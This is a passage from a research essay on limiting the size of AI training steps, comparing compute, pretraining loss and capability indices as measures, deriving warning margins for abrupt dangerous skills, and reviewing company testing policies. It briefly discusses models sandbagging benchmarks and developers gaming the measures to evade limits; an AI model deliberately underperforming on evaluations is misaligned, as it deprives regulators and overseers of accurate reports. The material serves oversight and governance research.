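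Opinions differ on how serious this is. In the comments on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman wrote that it must be easy to raise perplexity while barely hurting the abilities a developer cares about. Davidmanheim agreed that deliberate sabotage on a given dataset would be trivial, but thought the loss of a pretrained model was harder to game than most other plausible measures. Larsen and colleagues expect auditors to catch blatant cases and rule-makers to amend the standard over time. They conclude that limits on loss would be good, but worse than other ways of pacing AI. The section "Checking that a developer kept to the limit" covers the methods auditors could use.

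### A capability index

A capability index measures the finished model instead of its training. A plain average of benchmark scores would not work, because models take different tests and a benchmark stops telling them apart once they all score near 100%. Epoch AI builds its Epoch Capabilities Index with item response theory, which comes from educational testing and makes it possible to compare students who sat different exams. The basic formula is:

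expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model with a capability of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. At 150, it should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI.

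Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once from the published scores. It then sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. The index includes only models with at least four scores between 10% and 90%. Epoch AI makes no assumptions about compute or release dates in the calculation, so the index can show gains from any source.

The zero point of this scale is arbitrary, so a model at 150 is not 15% more capable than one at 130. A step limit would therefore have to cap the rise in points instead of the ratio. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. At 14 points a year, a seven-point step takes six months.

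But seven points is also about the width of the measurement error. Epoch AI puts Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0, with a 90% interval from 151.5 to 158.4. A developer and a regulator could reasonably disagree, from the same results, about whether a model had taken the full step.

Outsiders also cannot check Anthropic's scores. The company adapted Epoch AI's method and added hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. Epoch AI's public index does support Kaplan's ranking, with o1 at 142.7 and o3 at 147.1, close to his 142.5 and 149.

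A single score also leaves out a lot. A model could become much better at designing pathogens while its overall score barely moved, so the index can be used to decide when to test but cannot replace dangerous-capability evaluations. The score also can't be measured until a model exists, which is too late to keep a developer from training it.

Benchmarks are also among the easiest measures to game. *Training Compute Thresholds* warned in 2024 that companies could choose convenient tests or design models that do badly on a benchmark but keep the ability it is meant to measure. A model might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Companies normally want high scores for marketing, but a step limit would give them a reason to want low scores until the regulator approved the next run.

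### Gains without a new large run

Even a perfect count of pretraining operations would leave two routes open: more post-training, and more computing each time someone uses the model.

A 2023 study by Davidson and colleagues, cited in *Training Compute Thresholds*, had already shown the size of the first gap: improvements made after pretraining could be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. A developer under a threefold limit could therefore exceed the intended step several times over without starting a new run. *Training Compute Thresholds*, published in 2024, still counted only pretraining, partly because fine-tuning then took about 1% as much compute, and 14% in the largest case it cites. It also described such gains as unlikely to let a model skip several generations of scaling. Later that year, o1 gained 15.5 points at an almost unchanged loss, more than the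 frontier now advances in a year.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov measured how much recent progress would have continued under a cap on loss. The study covered 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov computed each base model's loss on fresh text and code, corrected for differences in tokenization, and predicted the model's score on the Epoch index from that loss and its release date. At a constant loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The top score among such models rose by 13.3 points a year, so progress under a cap on loss would have continued at about 52% of its actual pace (95% interval 35% to 75%).

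If the result holds for the leading companies, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the result would apply directly, particularly if a cap left post-training and using more compute when running models as the only ways to improve them. Companies would then put more effort into both. But a weak pretrained model may limit what post-training can achieve. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could probably build still smarter systems despite the cap.

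Reinforcement learning uses a lot of compute, and *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* explains why. In pretraining, a model learns from every token. In reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer marks right or wrong, it may have to write thousands or even millions of tokens to receive a single bit of information. A limit on the combined compute for pretraining and reinforcement learning would therefore restrict much of the work that a limit on pretraining alone leaves unrestricted.

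A limit on training operations does not restrict the second route, in which a developer lets a finished model reason for longer, or tries a problem many times and keeps the best answer. On many reasoning benchmarks, giving early reasoning models about a hundred times more computing per question raised their success rate from roughly 20% to 80%. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, a rise of that size normally takes about 13 index points, or nearly a year of frontier progress. The loss stays the same because reasoning before answering does not lower a model's perplexity, according to overfeed.news's report on OpenAI's post.

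Most users cannot afford a hundredfold increase in compute on every question, but a developer working on its own research, or a government attacking a valuable target, might pay for it. A rule based on a capability index therefore has to specify how much compute the model may use during the tests, and that budget should match the most a serious user would spend.

### Using several measures together

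The four measures fail in different places and become available at different times.

| Measure | When the value is known | What it leaves out | Easiest way to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Estimated before the run | Better methods, and computing at the time of use | Move work outside the counted run, or inflate the baseline |
| Effective compute | Forecast before the run, measured during it | Whatever the chosen performance measure leaves out | Choose a reference that understates the gain |
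| Pretraining loss | During the run | Post-training, and computing at the time of use | Train the model to predict a few tokens badly |
| Capability index | After training | Specific dangerous skills, and abilities the tests fail to draw out | Underperform on the benchmarks |

GPT-4.5 shows why a capability index cannot replace the other quantities. It scored below o1, so a limit on the index alone would have treated it as the smaller advance. Yet its lower loss showed it was the stronger pretrained model, and later reinforcement learning might have made it far more capable than o1. The index measures only ability that has already appeared, so loss and compute are useful as warnings of what post-training could still bring out. A developer that watched only the index could build a very strong pretrained model, pass every test, and then make a large jump in capability with a few weeks of further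 training.

A workable rule could require a developer to stop and test whenever any measure reaches its limit. Before a run, the developer would compare the number of planned operations, including those for reinforcement learning and synthetic data, with the number used for its most capable tested model. During the run, it would track the loss and convert it into effective compute using a reference curve fixed in advance. It would compute the index after pretraining and after each major round of post-training. For the move from GPT-4o to o3, a seven-point limit on the index would have required testing long before the index had gained the full 22 points, even though the loss barely moved.

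This rule would stop developers more often than a limit on any single measure, and some of the stops would be false alarms caused by noise in the index or a poor estimate of the floor. False alarms seem acceptable if each one leads to a few weeks of testing, but they would be much harder to justify if crossing any limit meant an indefinite halt. The rule is also harder to cheat, because a developer would have to hide operations, inflate its loss and depress its benchmark scores in the same model, and keep all three consistent for auditors with access to the training code.

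## Choosing how large a step to allow

The largest safe step depends on how abruptly dangerous abilities appear as models grow. If an ability develops gradually over a tenfold increase in compute, a developer can take fourfold or even sixfold steps and still test a model in which the ability is weak. But even a twofold step can miss the stage in between if the ability goes from rare to reliable within a single doubling. Researchers have found examples of gradual and fairly abrupt growth, and a simple calculation shows what each implies for the step ratio.

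### Calculating the warning margin

Suppose the success rate p on a dangerous task follows a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, in the logarithm of training compute C:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(log₁₀ C − m)))

Here m is the point at which the model succeeds half the time, and k is the steepness. The odds of success are p/(1 − p), and their natural logarithm rises by k with every tenfold increase in compute. To move from success rate p₁ to p₂, a developer therefore needs to multiply its compute by:

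10^([ln(p₂/(1 − p₂)) − ln(p₁/(1 − p₁))] / k)

Suppose tests detect the ability once the model succeeds 10% of the time, and the ability becomes dangerous at 50%. The odds rise from 1/9 to 1, so the expression in square brackets is ln 9, or 2.197. With k = 2, the warning margin is 10^(2.197/2), or 12.5x. With k = 4 it is 3.5x, and with k = 10 it is 1.7x.

A tested run may land inside the margin even if the step is larger than the margin. On a logarithmic scale, tested runs are log r apart and the margin is log(H/D) wide, where the ability becomes detectable at scale D and dangerous at scale H. If the developer has no idea where the margin lies, the chance that every tested run misses it is 1 − log(H/D)/log r, or zero if r is no larger than H/D.

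| Steepness k | Warning margin | Chance of missing it with 2x steps | 3x steps | 4x steps | 6x steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.5x | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 3.5x | 0% | 0% | 9% | 29% |
| 10 | 1.7x | 27% | 54% | 64% | 72% |

Any of these ratios is safe for gradual skills, but none is safe for very steep ones. If the last tested model scored just under 10% on a skill with k = 10, a fourfold step would take the next model to 98%, and even a twofold step would take it to 69%.

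The cutoffs for detection and danger matter as much as the steepness. If tests could detect the skill at 1% success instead of 10%, the margin would grow from 3.5x to 14x at k = 4, and from 1.7x to 2.9x at k = 10. Detection at 1% takes about 300 attempts, which give a 95% chance of at least one success. But danger may begin well below a 50% success rate. At a 10% success rate, an attacker who can retry without being caught has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. If harm begins at 20% and tests detect the skill at 10%, the margin at k = 4 is only 1.6x.

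Tasks with many stages have narrower margins. Suppose an attack requires the model to succeed at all ten of its stages, and the model's success rate on each stage rises gradually with compute (k = 2). The whole attack succeeds 10% of the time when each stage succeeds 79% of the time, and 50% of the time when each stage succeeds 93% of the time. Going from 10% to 50% on the whole attack therefore takes 4.4x the compute, compared with 12.5x for a one-stage task with the same k. A tester who runs only the full attack has a margin of 4.4x, but would see the model improving much earlier by also scoring each stage separately.

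### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli et al., 2022) uses three-digit addition to show how suddenly a skill can appear. OpenAI's GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right, while the 13-billion-parameter model got 8% and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80%.

OpenAI had trained these models on the same amount of text, so compute rose about 13.5-fold between the last two, which had 13 and 175 billion parameters. A logistic curve through 8% and 80% has a steepness of 3.4, which gives a warning margin of 4.4x. On that estimate, one of the best-known examples of a sudden ability would have shown warning signs under a fourfold limit. It looked so sudden partly because the GPT-3 family had no model between those two sizes. But two points can't rule out a sharper rise between them, and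 the earlier rise from under 1% to 8% seems to have been steeper.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, also from 2022, compared model families. GPT-3 rose clearly above chance on simple arithmetic at about 2×10²² training FLOP, while Google's LaMDA needed about 10²³. A developer that used LaMDA's results to predict how much compute its own model would need to learn arithmetic could have been wrong by a factor of five, which is larger than a fourfold step.

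Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the leaps come from how the tests are scored. More than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules. One gives credit only for an exactly correct answer, and the other only for choosing the right option. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for arithmetic, or used enough questions to measure very low success rates, the leaps became smooth curves.

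The danger can still rise abruptly when a more sensitive score rises gradually, because partial success often achieves nothing in practice. An exploit that is 90% correct usually fails, so an attack may go from useless to reliable over a small range of compute even if every skill behind it improves smoothly. The scoring explanation is therefore a stronger argument for better tests than for larger steps.

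Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that scoring was not the whole explanation. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them throughout training. On some tasks, performance stayed at the level of guessing until the pretraining loss fell below a threshold, then began to rise. For several of the tests, the threshold was about 2.2 on their data. It remained when they used smoother scoring. Models of different sizes with the same loss performed about equally well, which suggests that a developer should watch for new abilities at particular losses instead of particular amounts of compute, although the developer learns the threshold for a new ability only after crossing it.

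### Predicting one skill from smaller models

If developers could forecast a model's level of a dangerous skill before a training run, they could take larger steps when the forecast was low. Forecasts of average ability are quite good. Kaplan describes loss as an excellent tool for predicting how strong a model will be after pretraining. In Ivanov's study of open-weight models, loss and release date together explained 90% of the variation in Epoch Capabilities Index scores.

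Performance on individual tasks is much harder to predict. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalyzed published results on 46 tasks and found that only 39% followed a simple trend that would let a developer extrapolate from small models to large ones. On the others, performance was irregular, such as staying flat before a jump or getting worse with scale. Seemingly harmless changes to the experiment, such as using different text to measure the loss, could also make a predictable trend unpredictable. Many of these models were small, and the tasks were ordinary benchmarks, so 39% is not an estimate for dangerous skills at the frontier. But a developer that wants to justify a larger step with a forecast needs evidence that the particular skill is predictable.

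Chance can also make a capability seem to appear suddenly as models grow. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained many small models that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the training data. On some synthetic tasks, the models fell into two groups, those that learned the general rule and those that did not. The share that learned it rose gradually with model size, but a researcher who trained only one model at each size could see a sudden jump.

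Frontier developers usually train only one model at full scale. Suppose 30% of models at a given size would learn a dangerous skill. A developer that tests one model has a 70% chance of finding nothing, and its next run might produce the full skill even if the step is small. Training three models with different seeds would give a 66% chance that at least one showed the skill. Three full frontier runs are too expensive, but a developer could do this with smaller models.

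Some sudden changes are not random. Chang, Tu and Bergen tracked the loss on a million unseen tokens during five training runs in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*. The loss on individual tokens often rose or fell suddenly, but these changes were surprisingly consistent across runs. A developer that saves many checkpoints from one run may therefore learn where to expect some of the jumps in a similar run. This evidence is about single-token predictions, which are much simpler than dangerous skills.

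The unit of measurement can also create a jump. METR's time horizon is the time a human expert needs for software tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated it for 26 AI models and 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people between about 2 and 30 minutes barely get harder for AI as they get longer. A model therefore needs a much smaller gain in ability to go from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A regulator who set a danger threshold at 30 minutes would have had very little warning before a model crossed it.

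Nobody seems to have known which abilities would appear at which loss in frontier models. When OpenAI published its loss figures in November 2026, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote, in a post quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase, that no one on Earth had predicted this.

### How much capability comes with each step

Evidence from frontier models shows that, on average, a given increase in compute now comes with a larger gain than it used to. Epoch AI fitted two straight lines to the highest scores on its index from December 2021 to December 2025, using 149 models, of which 17 set a new record. The best fit had a break on April 8, 2024. The top score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it, about 1.85 times as fast.

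The break is fairly well supported, but its size and date are uncertain. The 90% interval is 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date. By one standard measure, two lines fit better than one in 90% of resampled datasets. Epoch AI did not compare the two lines with a smooth exponential curve, which would represent a gradual speed-up instead of one at a single point. METR's time horizon shows a smaller acceleration, of 40%, in October 2024.

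If compute grows fivefold a year, as above, a fourfold step takes 0.86 years. In that time, the top score rose by 7.2 points at the old pace and rises by 13.3 at the new one. A twofold step now comes with a rise of 6.7 points, nearly as much as a fourfold step before 2024. A regulator who was comfortable with fourfold steps in 2023 would therefore need roughly twofold steps today to get the same capability gain per step.

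These figures also give estimates of k for real benchmarks. A tenfold increase in compute takes 1.43 years at fivefold annual growth, and the top score rises by 22.1 points in that time. Multiplying that rise by a benchmark's slope on the index gives the benchmark's steepness, k. For WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks with a slope of 0.08, k is 1.8. For ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a slope of 0.21, k is 4.6.

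The resulting margins between 10% and 50% success are about 17x for WeirdML and 3.0x for ARC-AGI. At the pace before April 2024, the ARC-AGI margin would have been 7.5x. The uncertainty in Epoch AI's current trend alone puts the ARC-AGI margin anywhere from 2.5x to 3.7x. The calculation attributes all progress to raw compute, even gains that came from better algorithms and reinforcement learning, so it applies only while those keep improving at a similar rate. A dangerous skill also may not have the same slope as a puzzle benchmark. Still, the calculation gives the ratio some basis in data.

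Progress has not sped up on every kind of task. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found no acceleration on the second version of WeirdML, where models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused their recent reinforcement learning on working under such tight limits. Margins may therefore have narrowed most for the skills that developers train hardest, such as coding with tools, which are also useful for cyberattacks.

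The industry trend can hide a sharper change at one company. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024 and still running, nostalgebraist (2024) argues that the acceleration of 2024 happened at OpenAI, which then set the pace for the frontier. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. nostalgebraist suspects that both changes came from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic adopted later. If so, a developer's next step could be unusually large when it adopts a method that has already worked elsewhere. Because a step limit applies to individual developers, a ratio based on the industry average would be too loose in those cases.

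Index scores for successive OpenAI models fit this pattern, and the largest steps came with a new way of training models. According to Epoch AI, o1-preview scored 6.7 points above the GPT-4o model released a month earlier, and o1 added another 6.9 points three months later. OpenAI's record-setting models between December 2025 and April 2026 (GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro) improved by only 1.2 to 3.2 points at a time.

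### The sudden fall in OpenAI's loss

In November 2026, new data raised the possibility of another, much larger acceleration. In the METR analysis by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham described above, the loss of OpenAI's models fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. These rates come from two straight lines fitted to the data, excluding the most recent point, which is an unreleased internal model.

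If this pace continues, the loss would fall by 0.107 during the 8.2 months that an ordinary threefold step takes, compared with 0.015 at the pace before 2026. A threefold step from 0.76 would reach 0.65, skipping the range from 0.68 to 0.70 where Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities. A twofold step would reach 0.69, so the developer could test a finished model within that range.

Several findings cast doubt on whether the pace will continue. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish summary of METR's work, reports METR's estimate that OpenAI's loss fell four to ten times faster after the break, depending on how one fits the trend. Neither Epoch AI's capability index nor METR's own shows a break at the same time. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear.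 The two companies used different data, so their curves are not directly comparable.

Three METR researchers have proposed that the mismatch arises because models differ in how well they use long outputs, for example by reasoning for many steps before answering, as well as in loss. Improving this skill can raise benchmark scores while barely changing the loss, as happened at OpenAI before 2026. Progress may then have shifted toward pretraining, so the loss fell quickly while the indices kept rising at about the same rate. If so, neither the loss nor the index alone is enough to measure the size of a step.

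Don't Worry About the Vase reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement, and adds that OpenAI admits it used only a small amount of held-out data. One objection is that OpenAI measured the loss on code. Recent models train on more code, so their loss on it could fall faster than their general ability improves. Ivanov measured open-weight models on web text, code and miscellaneous data, found that the results on the three mixtures correlated strongly, and concluded that the choice of text made little difference. That weakens the objection, though it can't show how OpenAI's own training data changed.

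OpenAI also switched to a new tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, with GPT-4o in 2024. The switch came too early to explain a break in 2026, but it could have made the later acceleration look larger. The new tokenizer usually produces fewer tokens, which raises the average loss per token. If OpenAI did not correct for this, its earlier progress would look slower than it was.

*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on LessWrong, offers a more ordinary explanation, that the fast fall in loss is a one-time catch-up. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Around March 2026 it finished a model called Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. It then had enough unused computing power to train larger models in quick succession. On this view, the fast fall will end when the backlog runs out.

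This explanation makes the trend less alarming but strengthens the case for a step limit. After a stall, a developer has a weak last model, a stock of better methods and far more chips than before, so it could take a very large step. A limit on each run would force it to catch up in stages. Outsiders can't tell how large OpenAI's steps were, because the company published its losses without the training compute. Raschka says he would love to see the same chart with compute on the horizontal axis. Anyone choosing a ratio for OpenAI would most need to know what that chart would show, which is how far the loss fell with each doubling of compute.

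### Compute ratios between named models

Training-compute estimates exist for some well-known models. The table gives ratios calculated from Epoch AI's estimates, with METR's time horizon for each model.

| Models | Ratio of training compute | Change in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL to GPT-3 | 163x | 2 seconds to 9 seconds |
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 68x | 9 seconds to 5.4 minutes |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 3.1x | 5.4 minutes to 2.3 hours |
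| Qwen2-72B to Qwen2.5-72B | 2.6x | 2.2 minutes to 5.2 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.3x | 19 minutes to 56 minutes |
| DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek-R1 | 1.2x | 18 minutes to 27 minutes |

The early generations were far apart in compute. To go from GPT-3 to GPT-4 in steps of at most 3x, OpenAI would have had to train and test three models in between. Later increases in compute are much smaller, and they hardly track the gain in ability. GPT-5 used about three times the compute of GPT-4, but its time horizon was 26 times as long and its index score was 24 points higher. A fourfold limit on raw compute would have let OpenAI go from GPT-4 to GPT-5 without testing any model in between, although it did release several.

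The estimates are rough. Epoch AI's range for GPT-4 runs from 8.2×10²⁴ to 4.4×10²⁵ FLOP, and for GPT-5 from 2×10²⁵ to 2×10²⁶. At the extremes, GPT-5 could have used less than half as much compute as GPT-4, or 24 times as much. Some gains in time horizon also look larger than they are because they fall in the range where Fithian found longer tasks are barely harder.

xAI's models show how little compute a new method may need. Epoch AI assumes that Grok 4 had the same pretraining as Grok 3 and much more reinforcement learning, which implies a ratio between 1.1x and 1.8x. Its index score was 7.8 points higher, more than today's trend would give for a twofold step. Even a twofold limit would have allowed it.

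Effective compute measures the larger step more realistically. GPT-5 came out 2.4 years after GPT-4. If algorithms improved threefold a year, they contributed a factor of 14, and the total step in effective compute was about 44x. A threefold limit on effective compute would have required three tested models in between, while the same limit on raw compute would have required one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that the true rate could be tenfold a year or more, and that changing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates almost tenfold. At tenfold a year, the same step would be almost 800x.

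### The case for 2x, 3x, 4x or 6x

Nobody appears to have derived these numbers from data on how capabilities emerge. Threefold is the Berkeley group's example. The others match the intervals at which early company policies called for new tests: twofold at OpenAI, fourfold at Anthropic and sixfold at Google DeepMind. The companies published no calculation from capability data to support these intervals.

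The table uses the results above to make a rough comparison of the ratios. The second column gives the steepest skill that a step of each ratio can never skip, assuming that tests detect the skill at 10% success and it becomes dangerous at 50%. The third column gives the success rate at which tests would have to detect a skill as steep as ARC-AGI. The last two columns assume that compute grows fivefold a year and that the latest trends continue.

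| Step ratio | Steepest skill it always catches | Detection needed for a skill as steep as ARC-AGI | Rise in index per step | Fall in loss per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | k = 7.3 | 20% success | 6.7 points | 0.067 |
| 3x | k = 4.6 | 10% success | 10.6 points | 0.107 |
| 4x | k = 3.6 | 6% success | 13.3 points | 0.134 |
| 6x | k = 2.8 | 3% success | 17.2 points | 0.174 |

Sixfold steps are hard to defend because they would have a 17% chance of missing the margin for GPT-3's addition and a 39% chance for a skill as steep as ARC-AGI. Steps that large are safe only if dangerous skills grow gradually or tests are very sensitive.

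The case for fourfold steps depends on average capability rising smoothly. If dangerous skills follow the general index, and testers can score the separate stages of an attack, a developer will have warning well before a model becomes dangerous. Fourfold steps also leave almost three months for tests after a run of seven and a half months. But they would have a 21% chance of missing the margin for a skill like the one ARC-AGI measures, if tests detect that skill at 10% success.

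At that level of detection, threefold steps just fit the ARC-AGI margin. This is the best available support for the Berkeley figure, but the fit is partly luck because it depends on the choice of 10% and 50%. If tests detected the skill only at 20% success, the margin would shrink to 2.0x and the right step would be twofold.

A twofold limit is the safest choice if single skills are as unpredictable as Lourie and colleagues found, because a developer has to worry about many skills at once. If there are ten dangerous skills and each has an independent 5% chance of being missed, the chance of missing at least one is 40%. New methods could also make steps larger without warning. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027. However, twofold steps leave no time for testing between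 long runs unless the developer slows down, and the developer would still miss a very steep skill more than a quarter of the time.

A developer can get most of the benefit of smaller steps by testing in the middle of a larger one. With a threefold limit, it could pause at 1.73 times the scale of the last tested model, 58% of the way through the run, and test a checkpoint. The tested scales would then be a factor of 1.73 apart, close enough to catch any skill with k up to 9.2. The developer would have to give the checkpoint enough post-training to bring out its abilities, and wait for the results before continuing.

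On this evidence, a threefold limit with a test partway through is a reasonable starting point, provided the limit applies to effective compute and a large gain from reinforcement learning also triggers a test. Developers could justify a larger ratio by publishing success rates from many checkpoints on tasks related to dangerous skills. Those data would show how steeply the rates rise, and a regulator could then tighten or relax the ratio for each kind of skill.

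## Testing the model at each step

A step limit guarantees only that a developer stops at a model it can test. If the tests reveal only half of the model's ability, or if nobody has decided beforehand which result should halt training, the developer can follow the limit exactly and still train a dangerous model at the next step. The leading companies have published testing policies since 2023. Two incidents in July 2026 showed that testing can itself cause harm.

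### From forecast to record

Before the full training run, the developer trains a series of small models with the methods it plans to use, scores them on tasks related to each dangerous skill, and records the results it expects from the full run. Suppose the last tested model succeeded on 5% of a set of cyberattack tasks, and success rises with scale as steeply as it does on ARC-AGI (k = 4.6). If the full run is three times the scale of that model, the developer should expect 14% at a checkpoint 1.73 times its scale and 32% at the end.

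Single skills are hard to predict, so the forecast is most useful as a check. If the checkpoint scores 30% instead of 14%, the skill is growing much faster than the developer assumed, and the rest of the run is a bigger step than planned. In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) promised forecasts before every run, including the likelihood that the model would need the next level of safeguards, but described them as information for executives and the board, not as hard commitments.

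Next, the developer chooses when to test. The natural points are a set multiple of the last tested model's scale, the end of pretraining, each major round of reinforcement learning, the day before staff start using the model widely, and the weeks before release. A checkpoint from the middle of training can score badly for reasons that disappear by the end. It has not yet had its full post-training, and Anthropic warned in 2023 that performance may not rise in proportion to compute partway through a run. Anthropic's solution was to fine-tune checkpoints somewhat before testing them, and it expected that more dangerous models might need full post-training.

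Testers then try to draw out everything the model can do, which is called elicitation. They use a version without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, because a refusal hides an ability without removing it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, assumed that attackers might steal the model or use prompts to get past its safeguards. It required testers to consider the software tools, fine-tuning and expert prompting that an attacker could realistically use. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) committed the company to testing versions fine-tuned for each kind of misuse. To save time, testers can start with a quick test, such as a multiple-choice exam, and run the slower tests only if the model does well.

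The developer compares the results with thresholds it fixed before the run. Each skill needs a danger threshold, at which the model becomes dangerous, and a lower trigger, at which the developer must act. If the danger threshold is a 50% success rate and the trigger is 10%, the model in the example crosses the trigger at its checkpoint, when the run is 58% complete. If the developer ignored the result, finished the run and took another threefold step, the success rate would reach 81%.

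Anthropic's first policy set out in unusual detail what the company would do if a test suggested that a model in training was close to the next level. Training could continue if the safeguards for that level were ready. Otherwise, the company would pause and find out whether the test had been too cautious. If it had, the company would write new tests and amend the policy before resuming. If the model really was close to the next level, training would stay paused until the safeguards were in place. If the model had already passed that level, the company would lock down access to it at once, and its leaders would consider deleting it. Anthropic would also stop offering a released model to new customers if it turned out to be more capable than the tests had shown.

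The last step is to keep a record. Under version 2.2, staff wrote a report arguing that the model was far enough below each threshold, and the chief executive and a designated safety officer decided whether to accept it. The board and an outside trust saw the report before deployment. For a step limit, the record should also include the forecast, because comparing it with the result shows how much to trust the next forecast.

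### Testing intervals in company policies

Anthropic's first policy required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including in the middle of a run. It also required tests every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. The company said it would not test more often because developers train models in discrete sizes, testing a model mid-run takes effort, and serious evaluations are slow. A model might therefore pass a threshold between tests.

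To allow for this, Anthropic aimed for a sixfold buffer, so that its tests would trigger at one sixth of the effective compute at which a model became dangerous. The fourfold interval between tests fits inside this buffer. If a model just misses the trigger at 1 unit of effective compute, it is tested again at 4 units and becomes dangerous at 6. At a steady speed, going from 4 to 6 takes half as long as reaching 4 did, so training could continue while the evaluators worked. Anthropic published no data to support the sixfold figure. For a skill that improves as steeply as performance on ARC-AGI, a buffer of that size requires detecting the skill at about 3% success. The company also suggested that higher levels of risk might call for tests at every doubling of effective compute.

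Version 2.0, in October 2024, kept the fourfold interval but extended the three-month interval to six months. Anthropic explained that the three-month schedule had forced its teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods. It also dropped the sixfold buffer because the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large a buffer should be. That is a fair admission, but Anthropic kept the 4x figure even though the buffer had been the main reason for choosing it.

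Versions 2.1 and 2.2, from March and May 2025, did not change the rule. A model needed a comprehensive assessment if it was "notably more capable" than the last model that had received one, which meant a fourfold gain in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. The company hoped to finish each assessment within about a month. For models below that standard, the policy stated that "no further testing is necessary".

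A model three times as large as the last tested one could therefore go without a full assessment. If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, as estimated earlier, a developer reaches 3x after 4.9 months and 4x after 6.1, so a model released at five months would avoid both triggers. A threefold increase is enough to cross the whole warning margin for a skill that improves as steeply as ARC-AGI scores.

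The policy also applied the two triggers separately, without counting their combined effect. Anthropic informally estimated that post-training had been adding the equivalent of a threefold increase in compute each year. A model with 3.9 times the effective compute from pretraining and almost six months of those improvements would be about 6.7 times ahead of the last fully tested model (3.9 × 1.7), beyond even the old sixfold buffer. Three features of the policy reduced the problem. Every model still went through a preliminary assessment, the safety officer could order a full one at any time, and the company measured gains from the last *fully tested* model, so a second threefold step would have brought the total to ninefold and triggered the tests.

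Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped the fourfold interval. Under version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, the company instead publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those it has already analyzed, and within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research. The policy gives no number for "significantly". The rewrite also made some of the company's commitments depend on what competitors do.

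OpenAI began with a shorter interval. Its 2023 framework called for tests as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in ability, including whenever effective compute more than doubled or researchers made a major algorithmic breakthrough. The second condition was sensible because a new training method can make a model much more capable with almost the same compute. In April 2025, OpenAI put more weight on automated tests that it could run often, since its models were improving more frequently and sometimes without a major new training run. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, says that risk assessment "may take place throughout" a model's lifecycle, wording that does not commit the company to any interval.

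Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, had the widest spacing between tests. The company aimed to test at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. The framework's 2025 revisions replaced these figures with a general intention to test regularly.

| Policy | Date | When the developer tests |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1.0 | September 2023 | Every 4x in effective compute and every three months |
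| Anthropic, versions 2.0 to 2.2 | October 2024 to May 2025 | At 4x, or after six months of accumulated improvements |
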